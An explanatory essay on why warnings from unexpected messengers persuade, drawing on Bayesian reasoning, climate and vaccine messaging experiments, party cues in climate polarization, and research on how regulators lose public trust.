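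A Republican congressman who tells Republican voters that climate change is serious contradicts his party, risks his seat and resembles his audience. If the voters believe him, it is hard to tell which of these persuaded them. Democrats' reactions offer a clue. If people believe him because he has something to lose, he should persuade Democrats as well, but if they believe him because he is like them, he should mostly persuade Republicans.

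### What a warning against interest is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a warning about a hazard, it is:

```
chance the hazard is real, given a warning = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

p = chance that the hazard was real before the warning
r = how often this speaker warns when the hazard is real
f = how often this speaker warns when it is not
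```

Suppose residents think there is a 20% chance that solvent has reached their wells. They believe a company in this position would warn them 60% of the time if the wells were contaminated and 10% of the time if they were clean. A campaign group would warn them 95% of the time if the wells were contaminated and 80% of the time if they were clean. The table applies these rates to 100 similar sites, 20 of them contaminated.

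| | Warnings at 20 contaminated sites | Warnings at 80 clean sites | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 12 | 8 | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Campaign group | 19 | 64 | 19 of 83, or about 23% |

A warning from the company should therefore raise the residents' belief from 20% to 60%, while the same warning from the group should raise it only to about 23%. The group may sincerely think that any solvent in the ground is too much, but residents learn little from its warning because they would probably have heard it anyway.

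Reassurance, unlike a warning, should sway residents more when it comes from the group than from the company. The group gives no warning at 17 sites, only one of which is contaminated, so if it tells residents that their water is fine, their belief that the water is contaminated should fall to about 6%. Reassurance from the company should lower that belief only to 10%, because 8 of the 80 sites where the company gives no warning are contaminated.

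The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more often the speaker gives it when the hazard is real than when it is not. The company warns six times as often when the hazard is real, and the group 1.2 times as often. A speaker who warns 3% of the time whether or not the hazard is real will surprise everyone when he does, but his warning should leave belief at 20%. Politicians do not test wells or measure temperatures, so a congressman's warning is evidence only if something else makes him more likely to give it when the hazard exists. Perhaps he has talked to scientists and would not otherwise risk his seat. A voter who thinks the congressman wants donations from solar companies has little reason to change her mind.

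### Republican politicians on climate science

Political scientists Benegal and Scruggs (2018) found in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* that corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest. They describe their method in a Monkey Cage article, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). They ran a pilot with 970 people and a larger experiment with 1,338, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a short article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. One group read only the article, while the others also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

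The scientists' correction had a moderate effect on average. Republicans and independents responded most to a Republican source, especially on whether climate change is serious, where the Republican correction did up to 15% better than the scientists' one. A correction from Democrats was only slightly better than none. Scruggs says in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* that partisanship increasingly influences how credible science seems, which may be why the scientists did not do better.

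Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. Similarity between speaker and audience cannot explain this, since Democratic politicians resemble Democratic voters more. The result fits the idea that people give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests. But all the participants had just read an article in which a Republican denied the science, and a rebuttal from his own party may be especially damaging to that article. A Republican who raised the subject unprompted might have less effect.

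Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, found a less clear pattern. In July 2018 they gave 1,850 people, also from Mechanical Turk, one of two appeals for action to cut greenhouse gas emissions. One described coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires, and the other described migration and possible wars over land or water as a threat to national security. Each appeal had five versions, which named climate scientists, military leaders, Republican Party leaders, Democratic Party leaders or nobody as the source, making ten groups of about 185 people.

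Naming military leaders as the source of an appeal strengthened the belief that climate change threatens national security, even when the appeal was about the environment. But support for laws promoting renewable energy did not increase when military leaders made the security appeal. When Republican leaders made the security appeal, people were less likely to think that climate research is politically motivated or that human-caused climate change is a hoax. Support for the laws also rose, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

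Climate scientists were no more persuasive than an unnamed source when the message was about the environment, although Bolsen and colleagues had predicted they would be. When scientists made the security appeal, support for the laws fell, and so did belief that climate change is happening. Even if readers thought climate scientists should not be talking about war, that would hardly explain why the readers became less sure about the climate.

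An environmental appeal from Republican leaders increased Republican readers' belief in the environmental threat and in the scientific consensus. The same appeal from Democratic leaders made them more likely to call climate change a hoax. Few of the sources affected the responses of Democrats, most of whom were already near the top of the scales.

These results need some caution because there are so many comparisons. Four sources, two appeals and seven questions make 56 comparisons with an unnamed source, even before dividing the sample by party. At the p = 0.10 threshold that Bolsen and colleagues sometimes use, five or six would appear significant by chance. They report about a dozen, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. However, every result for the security appeal depends on the same comparison group. If the 185 or so people in it happened to be unusually worried about the climate,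 both scientists and Democratic leaders would appear to have done harm.

"Republican Party leaders" is also an ambiguous source. If one congressman calls for action on climate change, he is breaking with his party, but if the leaders do so together, a reader could reasonably conclude that the party has changed its position. The experiment does not show whether Republican readers were impressed by a politically risky statement or were following their party.

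Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that these messages did little to correct misperceptions, and they note that earlier studies on climate often failed to isolate the effect of mentioning a consensus. In Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland's *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, an experiment with 1,915 people, recommending that individuals change their behaviour made them less willing to act, whether or not the recommendation came from a climate scientist.

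### A month of advertisements

Participants in these experiments read what the researchers gave them. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues instead tested messengers in ordinary online ads, which people could scroll past. Their trial, published in 2021, took place in two politically competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters.

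For a month in the summer of 2019, the researchers showed videos on Facebook, YouTube and other websites in randomly chosen ZIP codes. Four people argued in the videos that the planet is warming and that humans are the cause: an evangelical Christian academic, a retired Air Force general, the Republican president of a think tank, and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina. Residents there received about seven videos each on average. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them from areas with the videos. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement afterwards.

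| | Areas with videos | Areas without |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans: global warming is real | 40% | 33% |
| Republicans: humans cause it | 29% | 19% |
| Republicans: it will harm future generations | 41% | 25% |
| Democrats: global warming is real | 93% | 87% |
| Democrats: humans cause it | 85% | 76% |

The second survey included 540 Republicans. If half of them lived in areas with the videos, each difference among Republicans has a margin of error of about 8 points, and probably more because the study assigned the videos to whole ZIP codes. The 7-point difference in the first row could therefore be due to chance, but the 16-point difference on future generations probably is not.

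The trial shows that the campaign changed some beliefs, but not that its choice of messengers was the reason. Nobody saw the same arguments from a Democrat or an unknown narrator, so the facts in the videos might explain most of the effect. The Democrats' results suggest this. Although the researchers designed the videos for Republicans, Democrats differed by 6 and 9 points and Republicans by 7 and 10 on the two statements for which the table has figures for both parties. This resembles Coppock's finding that people on opposite sides tend to move in the same direction when they receive the same information.

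The trial also does not show how long the effects lasted, or whether the videos would work in heavily Republican districts. Benegal and Scruggs, like Bolsen and colleagues, report only what people thought soon after reading. Kumkale and colleagues found that the advantage of a credible source usually shrinks within weeks. A surprising speaker might be easier to remember, but none of these studies tested that.

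### Researchers who use a lot of energy at home

People can also judge from a speaker's conduct whether he believes what he says. A climate researcher who buys green electricity at a higher price is paying a cost he asks others to pay, while one who heats a large house and does nothing to reduce his emissions may seem not to take his own warning seriously. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) tested how much such conduct matters.

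In a May 2017 study, 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. He also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Afterwards someone asked him about his own home. Half the participants read that he described a modest house, efficient appliances and a low energy bill, and the other half read that he described a large house and a high bill.

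The researcher's average credibility was 0.51 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, on a scale from −1 to +1. Part of this large drop comes from how credibility was measured. The score is the average of six items, including whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice and whether he has good reasons for his behaviour. Readers could disagree with both of these without doubting anything he said about the climate. If every reader moved from "agree" to "disagree" on just those two items, his credibility would fall by 0.33, or three-quarters of the difference.

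The researcher's high energy bill had a smaller effect on support for his policy, lowering it by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, the drop was only 0.07 points and not statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error that Attari and colleagues report, 0.2 points is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Attari and colleagues also found that readers who considered the researcher credible were much more supportive of his policy, and they conclude that credibility is plausibly the main influence on support. But readers rated his credibility after giving their opinion of the policy, and those who already liked a carbon tax may have found him more credible because he recommended it. The randomly assigned differences in his energy use are more reliable evidence, and they suggest that credibility has a more modest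 influence.

A separate experiment with 1,772 people described a fictional researcher who had once flown all over the world or used a lot of energy at home, but had since cut down partly or completely. Readers found him about as credible as a researcher with a low footprint in the earlier work, even when he had cut down only partly, such as by flying to only two talks a year. People seem to have judged him by his current behavior. However, all these readers read about a fictional researcher once, while a real one may have opponents who keep bringing up the old flights.

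### The HPV vaccine and four invented professors

Research on vaccines shows the role of resemblance more clearly. Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. In 2007, while American states were debating whether to require HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, Kahan, Braman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,538 adults, reported in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (2008). They had already measured the participants' values on two scales. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical (favouring fixed social roles and ranks), and the other from communitarian to individualist.

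A control group only rated the vaccine's risks and benefits. Another group first read two short, unsigned arguments, one for universal vaccination and one against it. The largest group read the same arguments beside photographs of two fictional professors and the titles of their books. Kahan and colleagues had invented four professors, one for each combination of values, and matched them with the arguments at random. The hierarchical individualist, who had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, could therefore appear as arguing for the vaccine or against it.

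They then placed each reader and each professor on a grid formed by the two scales and compared the distances between them:

```
affinity = distance from the vaccine's supporter − distance from its opponent
```

A reader 1.2 points from the supporter and 0.4 from the opponent has an affinity of 0.8, the difference between the two distances. Each point of affinity was associated with 0.19 more perceived risk on a four-point scale, so this reader would rate the risk about 0.15 points higher than someone equally close to both professors. The table gives the estimated risk for two groups with opposite values.

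| Arrangement of the professors | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist argues against the vaccine, egalitarian communitarian for it | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both professors equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| The two professors change sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

When the professors changed sides, hierarchical individualists saw less risk in the vaccine and egalitarian communitarians saw more, so most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared. Perceived risk did not fall overall, since the average of the two groups is about 2.85 in every row. A health agency can choose its own spokesperson, but the bottom row also requires an egalitarian who argues against vaccination, and the agency cannot choose who speaks for its critics.

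The study tests how a professor's resemblance to the reader affects his persuasiveness. The equation behind the figures in the table assumes that this effect is the same whichever side he takes, so it cannot show whether an ally who argues for an unexpected position is more or less persuasive than one who argues for the expected one.

The arguments also mattered. People who read the unsigned pair of arguments rated the risk at 2.81 on average, compared with 2.31 among those who read none. This half-point difference is larger than the change of about a third of a point in either group when the two professors swapped sides. The balanced debate probably introduced many people to objections they had not heard before.

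### From intentions to vaccinations

Kahan and colleagues measured how risky people thought the vaccine was, not whether they would accept it. Studies of other vaccines have come closer to measuring acceptance. Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed unvaccinated Republicans either an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccination by leading Republicans, an endorsement by leading Democrats, or neutral material. Intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral material, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic endorsement.

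Many people who tell a survey they intend to get vaccinated never make an appointment. Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted vaccinations rather than intentions. In October 2021 they spent about $100,000 to show YouTube users a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines in interviews on Fox News. They compared counties that did and did not receive the advertisement, and estimated an average of 103 extra vaccinations in each of 1,014 counties, or about 104,000 in total.

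If that estimate is right, each extra vaccination cost about a dollar. But the one-tailed p-value was 0.097, meaning that if the advertisement did nothing, an increase at least this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in ten. The true effect could be zero. Even a fraction of the estimated effect would justify the advertisement's low cost, so a health agency could reasonably run it without being sure that it works.

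Trump's administration had run the programme to speed up the vaccines' development, and he wanted credit for it, so in these videos he was not speaking against his interest. His supporters trusted him for other reasons, and he was an unexpected messenger only because many of them were reluctant to be vaccinated.

Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) tested speakers who resembled their audience but were not contradicting a party position. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, they varied who recommended a flu vaccine to Black and white American men without a college education. Laypeople of the viewer's own race were the most effective, especially among the men least willing to be vaccinated. Doctors know more about vaccines, but these men may have felt that they had little in common with a doctor. But the flu vaccine is familiar and its message is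 simple, so a layperson might be less effective for a new hazard that viewers have questions about.

### What defection costs the messenger

When a speaker contradicts his own group, its members may conclude that the hazard must be real or that he was never really one of them. Bayes' rule can account for both conclusions at once.

Suppose a conservative voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real and a 90% chance that her congressman is a loyal conservative. She believes a loyal conservative would warn about the hazard 15% of the time if it were real and 2.5% of the time if it were not. She thinks a disloyal one would warn 60% of the time either way, because he would want to please the other side. The table shows how often she would expect a warning in 1,000 such situations.

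| | Hazard real | Hazard not real |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal congressman | 27 warnings in 180 | 18 warnings in 720 |
| Disloyal congressman | 12 warnings in 20 | 48 warnings in 80 |

If she were certain of his loyalty, his warning would raise her belief in the hazard to 27 out of 45, or 60%, as the company's warning did for the residents. With a 10% doubt about his loyalty, her belief in the hazard rises only to 39 out of 105, or about 37%, and her belief that he is loyal falls from 90% to 43%. A small initial doubt therefore removes more than half of his warning's effect on her belief in the hazard and makes her less likely to listen to him on anything else.

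The climate experiments with party politicians, by Benegal and Scruggs and by Bolsen and colleagues, did not test this directly, because they measured opinions about climate change, not about the messenger. Readers also saw these politicians only once and had no reason to follow them afterwards. The professors in Kahan and colleagues' study had an advantage that real defectors may lack, since their book titles showed readers their values just as they took an unexpected side.

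Inglis's career suggests that an unexpected messenger can lose a great deal by speaking out. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he says that when he entered Congress, all he knew about climate change was that the Democrat Al Gore wanted action on it, which was reason enough for him to oppose it. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped to change his mind. In 2010, after he had called for action on climate change, he lost the Republican primary for his seat. His stance on climate may not have been the only reason, but other Republicans in Congress could easily have taken his defeat as a warning.

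A defection is informative because it carries that kind of risk. Voters would learn less from hearing a Republican endorse climate science if doing so were politically safe. But politicians who take the risk may lose the position that gave them an audience. Their warnings also become less surprising with repetition. Inglis later helped develop advertisements about climate change for Republicans, and voters who know him for that work now expect him to warn them, much as the residents expect a warning from the campaign group.

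## Party leaders and the polarization of hazards

Inglis first opposed action on climate change because Al Gore supported it. He was relying on a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leaders stand that people use to decide their own position. Few voters can check a climate model, just as few residents can check a soil sample, and finding out what the parties think takes much less effort. If the parties disagree about a hazard, their voters may come to disagree too, even on facts such as whether the planet is warming.

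### Following one side and recoiling from the other

Voters who use party cues may follow their own party's leaders, or they may react against the other party's leaders, as Inglis did. Suppose half of Republican voters worry about a new hazard before any politician mentions it. Democratic leaders then warn about it, and Republican leaders dismiss it. The table shows what share of Republican voters would worry afterwards if each cue that affects them lowers that share by 20 points.

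| What Republican voters have heard | If they only follow their own leaders | If they only recoil from Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from either party | 50% | 50% |
| Only the Democrats' warning | 50% | 30% |
| Only the Republicans' dismissal | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

Once both parties have spoken, polls would show the same fall from 50% to 30% under either mechanism. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need a period when voters heard mostly from one party, or an experiment that shows participants one cue at a time.

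Even an experiment may not isolate recoil from the other party. A Republican who reads that Democrats want a carbon tax can guess that Republican leaders oppose it, and may be following that guess. Learning that Republican leaders also want the tax should then cancel the effect, but it might not if she simply dislikes agreeing with Democrats.

### Climate opinion since 1990

Environmental protection once had the support of both American parties. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recalls that the Senate passed the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act unanimously. In 1990 the House voted 401 to 25 to extend the law, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the bill. In 2015 Inhofe brought a snowball into the Senate chamber, where he was by then chairman of its environment committee, to cast doubt on global warming.

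Voters changed too. Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. In 1990 Gallup asked people how much they worried about it and five other environmental problems. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) found almost no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans on any of the six. Guber then added the six answers into a worry score from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and gender held constant, a liberal Democrat would have scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

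The next table tracks responses to two other Gallup questions. The 1998 and 2008 figures come from Guber, and the rest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 poll.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of global warming have already begun, 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| The same, 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| The same, 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
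| Humans are the main cause, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| The same, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Between 1998 and 2008, the parties moved 36 points apart on the first question, and Democrats accounted for 30 of those points. Republicans' reaction against Gore could therefore explain only a small part of that change, while Democrats following him might explain much more. Republicans have moved further than Democrats on this question since 2008, and on whether humans are causing warming since 2001.

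Some of the gap may also come from people changing parties. Gallup interviews different people each year, and a Republican who worries about the climate may start calling herself an independent. The remaining Republicans would then look more sceptical even if nobody had changed their mind about the climate.

National averages hide most of this division. *Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2017), a review of American polling, found little meaningful long-term change in overall opinion, because the parties' voters had moved in opposite directions. The division also extends to policy. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in that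 survey wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked.

### Organized doubt or Democratic cues

The best-known explanation for Republican scepticism comes from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame a long campaign by conservative think tanks, industry groups and contrarian scientists to spread doubt, helped by journalists who gave both sides equal space. Polls on environmental spending fit this account reasonably well. According to The Society Pages (2014), the sociologists McCright, Xiao and Dunlap found that the gap between the parties held steady from 1974 to 1990 and then grew substantially, and they connect the growth to conservative foundations and their allies.

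In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue instead that Democratic leaders provoked a backlash. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They also used software to track which politicians appeared in climate news and what they said. They summarize this and their earlier work in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*.

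Organized doubt was less common in their news data than the usual explanation implies. People and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25% of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but they denied the science in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The share of stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Only 8% of stories gave doubters equal weight or openly rejected the science.

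Democratic politicians were much more prominent, at times appearing in more than half of climate stories, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10% of stories, and their messages were mixed. Fewer than 20% of those messages cast doubt on the science under George W. Bush, but more than 40% opposed either the science or policies to cut emissions in Barack Obama's second term. In 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, Al Gore alone featured in more than half of Fox News stories on climate change, and about 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him.

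This is close to the second row of the first table, in which Republican voters hear mainly from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula found that scepticism rose and fell with party cues, especially Democratic ones. The Breakthrough Institute essay reports that the Democratic cues appeared to come before Republican scepticism changed. In a separate experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science gave more sceptical answers.

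The order of events does not settle what caused the scepticism, because Democrats are in the news about climate change when they are promoting a bill, and a bill also brings out its opponents, whose radio appearances and local meetings never reach the national papers. Brulle and Jenkins found that public concern rose briefly at the height of the Democratic push for the 2009 climate bill in the House, then fell sharply once Republicans campaigned against it in the Senate. Their measure covers the whole public, so concern among Republicans might have moved differently, but the timing fits Republican cues better than Democratic ones.

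Counting news stories has limits. Bohr (2020) warns in *Reporting on climate change* that studies of prestigious newspapers may misrepresent what most readers see. Merkley and Stecula partly answer this objection by including Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. A count also treats every mention as equally persuasive. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the climate communicator George Marshall argues that a confident performer with a good story will always persuade better than a nervous scientist full of caveats. If he is right, even a quarter of the coverage could do a lot of damage.

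Evidence for recoil from other experiments is mixed. Republicans recoiled from the Democratic leaders' environmental appeal in Bolsen and colleagues' study, but the Democratic correction that Benegal and Scruggs tested did not backfire overall. The parties had also begun to diverge years before Gore's film. An earlier Gallup article dates the widening gap on environmental spending to the late 1990s and singles out 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol gave leaders of both parties an issue to dispute.

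The two explanations are compatible if the organized campaign of doubt mainly influenced politicians. Merkley and Stecula accept that it may have influenced Republican office holders. If it persuaded them to stop supporting climate policy, Democrats would have been the only prominent politicians calling for action, and Republican voters could have become sceptical in reaction to them without ever reading a think tank's report. The campaign would still have been a cause of that scepticism, but measuring only denial in the news would not reveal it.

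American conservatives doubt the science on evolution as well as climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but their views on evolution were no different. He also compared periods and countries and ran an experiment, and concluded that changes in political rhetoric strongly affect opinion on global warming. Doubts about evolution must have other sources, so party cues do not explain every case in which one side rejects a scientific consensus.

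### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

Hepatitis B and HPV make a closer comparison. *Global challenges of implementing human papillomavirus vaccines* explains that both viruses spread through intimate contact and can cause cancer, although hepatitis B also spreads through blood. American states require schoolchildren to have the hepatitis B vaccine, and this caused little political trouble, whereas the HPV vaccine caused a great deal.

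Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, trace the difference to how each vaccine reached the public. Health officials handled the hepatitis B vaccine through the same administrative process as every other required childhood vaccine. The HPV vaccine went through state legislatures, where the parties fought over it, and Kahan and Landrum blame decisions by its manufacturer, Merck. As a result, according to Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, most people first heard of the proposal to vaccinate all girls from cable news and other partisan coverage of those fights, which featured rival experts who visibly belonged to opposing cultural groups.

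The federal advisory committee on vaccines recommended HPV vaccination for girls in 2006 and for boys in 2011. *The feminization of HPV* reports that attempts to require the vaccine for school entry failed in Kentucky, New York, New Mexico and Texas. Only Virginia and the District of Columbia passed and implemented such laws, and Virginia's lets parents opt out so easily that nobody can enforce it.

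The comparison between the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines shows that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus does not have to divide people by party, but it cannot show that the legislative route caused the division over HPV, because the vaccines differed in other ways. Americans have usually received the hepatitis B vaccine as babies, long before their parents think about them having sex, while girls were due to get the HPV vaccine at 11 or 12. Limiting the HPV vaccine to girls at first also made their sexual behaviour a more obvious topic.

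The fact that HPV does not spread in classrooms is a weaker explanation for opposition to requiring the vaccine in schools, because schools require the hepatitis B vaccine and hepatitis B does not normally spread through classroom contact either. Policymakers and doctors quoted in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries* gave this reason for objecting to a school requirement, and one paediatrician said that existing requirements covered only diseases that spread in classrooms.

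Comparing different routes for the same vaccine would be a better test. In 2015 Rhode Island became the first state to require HPV vaccination through its health department rather than its legislature. If the route matters, Democrats and Republicans there should have disagreed less about the vaccine than those in similar states where legislators debated it, unless they had already picked up the national argument. The experiment with four invented professors supports the same idea, because most of the disagreement over the vaccine disappeared when the professors changed sides.

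### COVID-19

Americans polarized over COVID-19 in months instead of decades. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, many Republican politicians at first called the virus a hoax or no worse than flu, then reversed course as the outbreak worsened in early 2020, and Republican voters' opinions shifted with them. The parties' messages later diverged, which contributed to growing divisions in what people believed and how they behaved.

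In the early shift, Republican voters moved closer to the Democratic position when their own leaders did, which suggests they were following those leaders rather than recoiling from Democrats. But voters and leaders may both have been reacting to the rising death toll. By October 2021, when the YouTube advertisements with Donald Trump's endorsement ran, many people had already made up their minds about the vaccine, which may be one reason the advertisements' effect was too small to establish.

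The dispute over COVID-19 may have made other vaccines harder to promote. *Context-specific strategies for enhancing HPV vaccination*, a 2026 study, interviewed people in several parts of the United States who know about HPV vaccination. They described opposition to vaccine requirements from government figures and political groups, and efforts to loosen existing ones. They also mentioned older worries about promiscuity, so not all of the resistance came from the pandemic.

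### Protecting an identity or trusting a source

Kahan attributes these divisions to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to accept or reject evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. One person's opinion of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a rancher who says he accepts the science may lose friends over it. He therefore has more to gain from agreeing with his neighbours than from being right. Kahan cites the HPV experiment as evidence in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* and adds that news reports of conflict between groups over the vaccine divided people further.

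A rival view is that partisans reason sensibly but trust different sources. Suppose a Democratic voter and a Republican voter each think there is a 50% chance that a hazard is real, and Democratic leaders then warn about it. The Democratic voter believes that these leaders warn about 80% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones, so by Bayes' rule her belief should rise to 80%. The Republican voter believes that they warn 90% of the time whether or not a hazard is real, so his belief should stay at 50%. The two now disagree by 30 points, and neither has reasoned incorrectly, although at least one is wrong about how often Democratic leaders warn about real and unreal hazards.

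This view explains recoil less well. A voter who thinks a warning is worthless should ignore it. His belief in the hazard should fall only if he thinks Democrats are more likely to warn about a hazard when it is not real. If he thought they warned about 60% of real hazards and 80% of unreal ones, his belief would fall from 50% to 43%. That would be an odd view, but he might hold it if he thought politicians chose doubtful hazards to justify taxes they already wanted. His belief might also fall because he uses the warning to guess what his own leaders think.

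Much of the existing evidence fits both views. In Guber's 2010 data, Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried more about it than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. Kahan could explain this by saying that informed people are better at defending their group's position. But informed partisans have probably also heard more from the sources they trust, and under the rival view that alone would make their opinions diverge. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that partisans moved towards arguments against their own leader is easier to explain if people weigh evidence sensibly. However, those partisans were answering a survey, where agreeing with the other side carries no penalty.

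A stronger test would manipulate trust and identity separately. Researchers could first let people learn how accurate several sources are on hazards with no party associations, much as Twyman and colleagues did with their advisers. The same sources would then assess a polarized hazard. The most accurate source should gain influence over everyone if partisans rely on trust, but if they are protecting an identity, that source's record should count for less when its assessment contradicts their party.

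Researchers could also pay some participants for correct answers and tell others that their friends will see their answers. Neither step changes how reliable the sources are, so a difference in answers would suggest that people had been protecting their standing. They might only have misreported their beliefs, though, and a follow-up question with money at stake and no audience would help check that.

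### Keeping a hazard out of party politics

Childhood vaccination still had largely bipartisan support in 2013. Data from the Cultural Cognition Project (2013) showed that conservatives were slightly more concerned about vaccines, but the difference was tiny compared with the divisions over other disputed risks. Science 2.0 quotes Kahan's warning from the same year against grouping doubts about vaccines with doubts about evolution and climate change. Fierce critics of vaccination were few and were not concentrated in either party, and he thought that telling the public otherwise could create a partisan divide.

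Merkley and Stecula draw a similar lesson in the Breakthrough Institute essay. They think campaigners often have to choose between making an issue prominent and keeping it out of party politics, because attention attracts politicians, who then take sides. They therefore advise against seeking legislation on scientific questions that don't need it. This may be good advice for an established vaccine that doctors can promote quietly, but it is less useful for greenhouse gases or a pandemic, which governments have to deal with.

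The Clean Air Act suggests that prominent issues do not always divide people. In 1970 the environment was one of the most prominent issues in the country, and Guber argues that strong public demand gave politicians in both parties little reason to oppose action. She quotes a remark from the period that smog irritated the eyes and noses of Republicans and Democrats alike. People could judge smog for themselves, so they needed party cues less than they do for a slow change in global temperature. When public attention faded, politicians were freer to return to their party's usual preferences.

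Once a hazard has become partisan, agreement between leaders is probably the most promising remedy. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that the public divides along ideological lines when leaders do, and much less when leaders agree. Merkley and Stecula cite surveys in which state and local politicians widely agreed across parties that global warming exists and on policies to address it. Those politicians could carry this message to their own voters, although it is riskier for them to express these views in a campaign than in a survey.

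Republican voters have so far shown little sign of a reversal. The share who told Gallup that the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, while the share who said the news underestimates it rose from 6% to 14%. But the share who worried a great deal about global warming fell to 6% in the same poll, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

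## How regulators lose trust and whether openness restores it

A food or nuclear regulator needs people of every party to believe it, whereas a politician can win elections while half the country distrusts her. Officials often assume that they can lose this trust in a day and will need years to regain it. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) distinguish baseline trust, how far people trust an organization in general, from marginal trust, the change produced by a new piece of information. Most surveys measure baseline trust, but policymakers usually already know that theirs is low and want to know what would raise it.

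### Forty-five news stories about a nuclear plant

The asymmetry principle, from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), is the idea that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and his colleagues gave students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant. For example, one item reported that the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments, and another that its record keeping was poor. The students rated each item as if it were the only one, according to the description of the archived data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). They said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and how strongly.

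Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. The good news that raised trust most was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would have legal authority to shut the plant down, but an effect of that size would have been unremarkable among the bad items.

Slovic offered several explanations for why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Accidents and lies are distinct events that newspapers report, while safe operation is a long run of uneventful days. People judge someone dishonest after a few dishonest acts but need to see many honest ones before they judge him honest. They find bad news more believable than good news. Distrust also tends to preserve itself, because people who distrust a manager avoid him or interpret his actions in the worst way, and so miss evidence that might change their minds.

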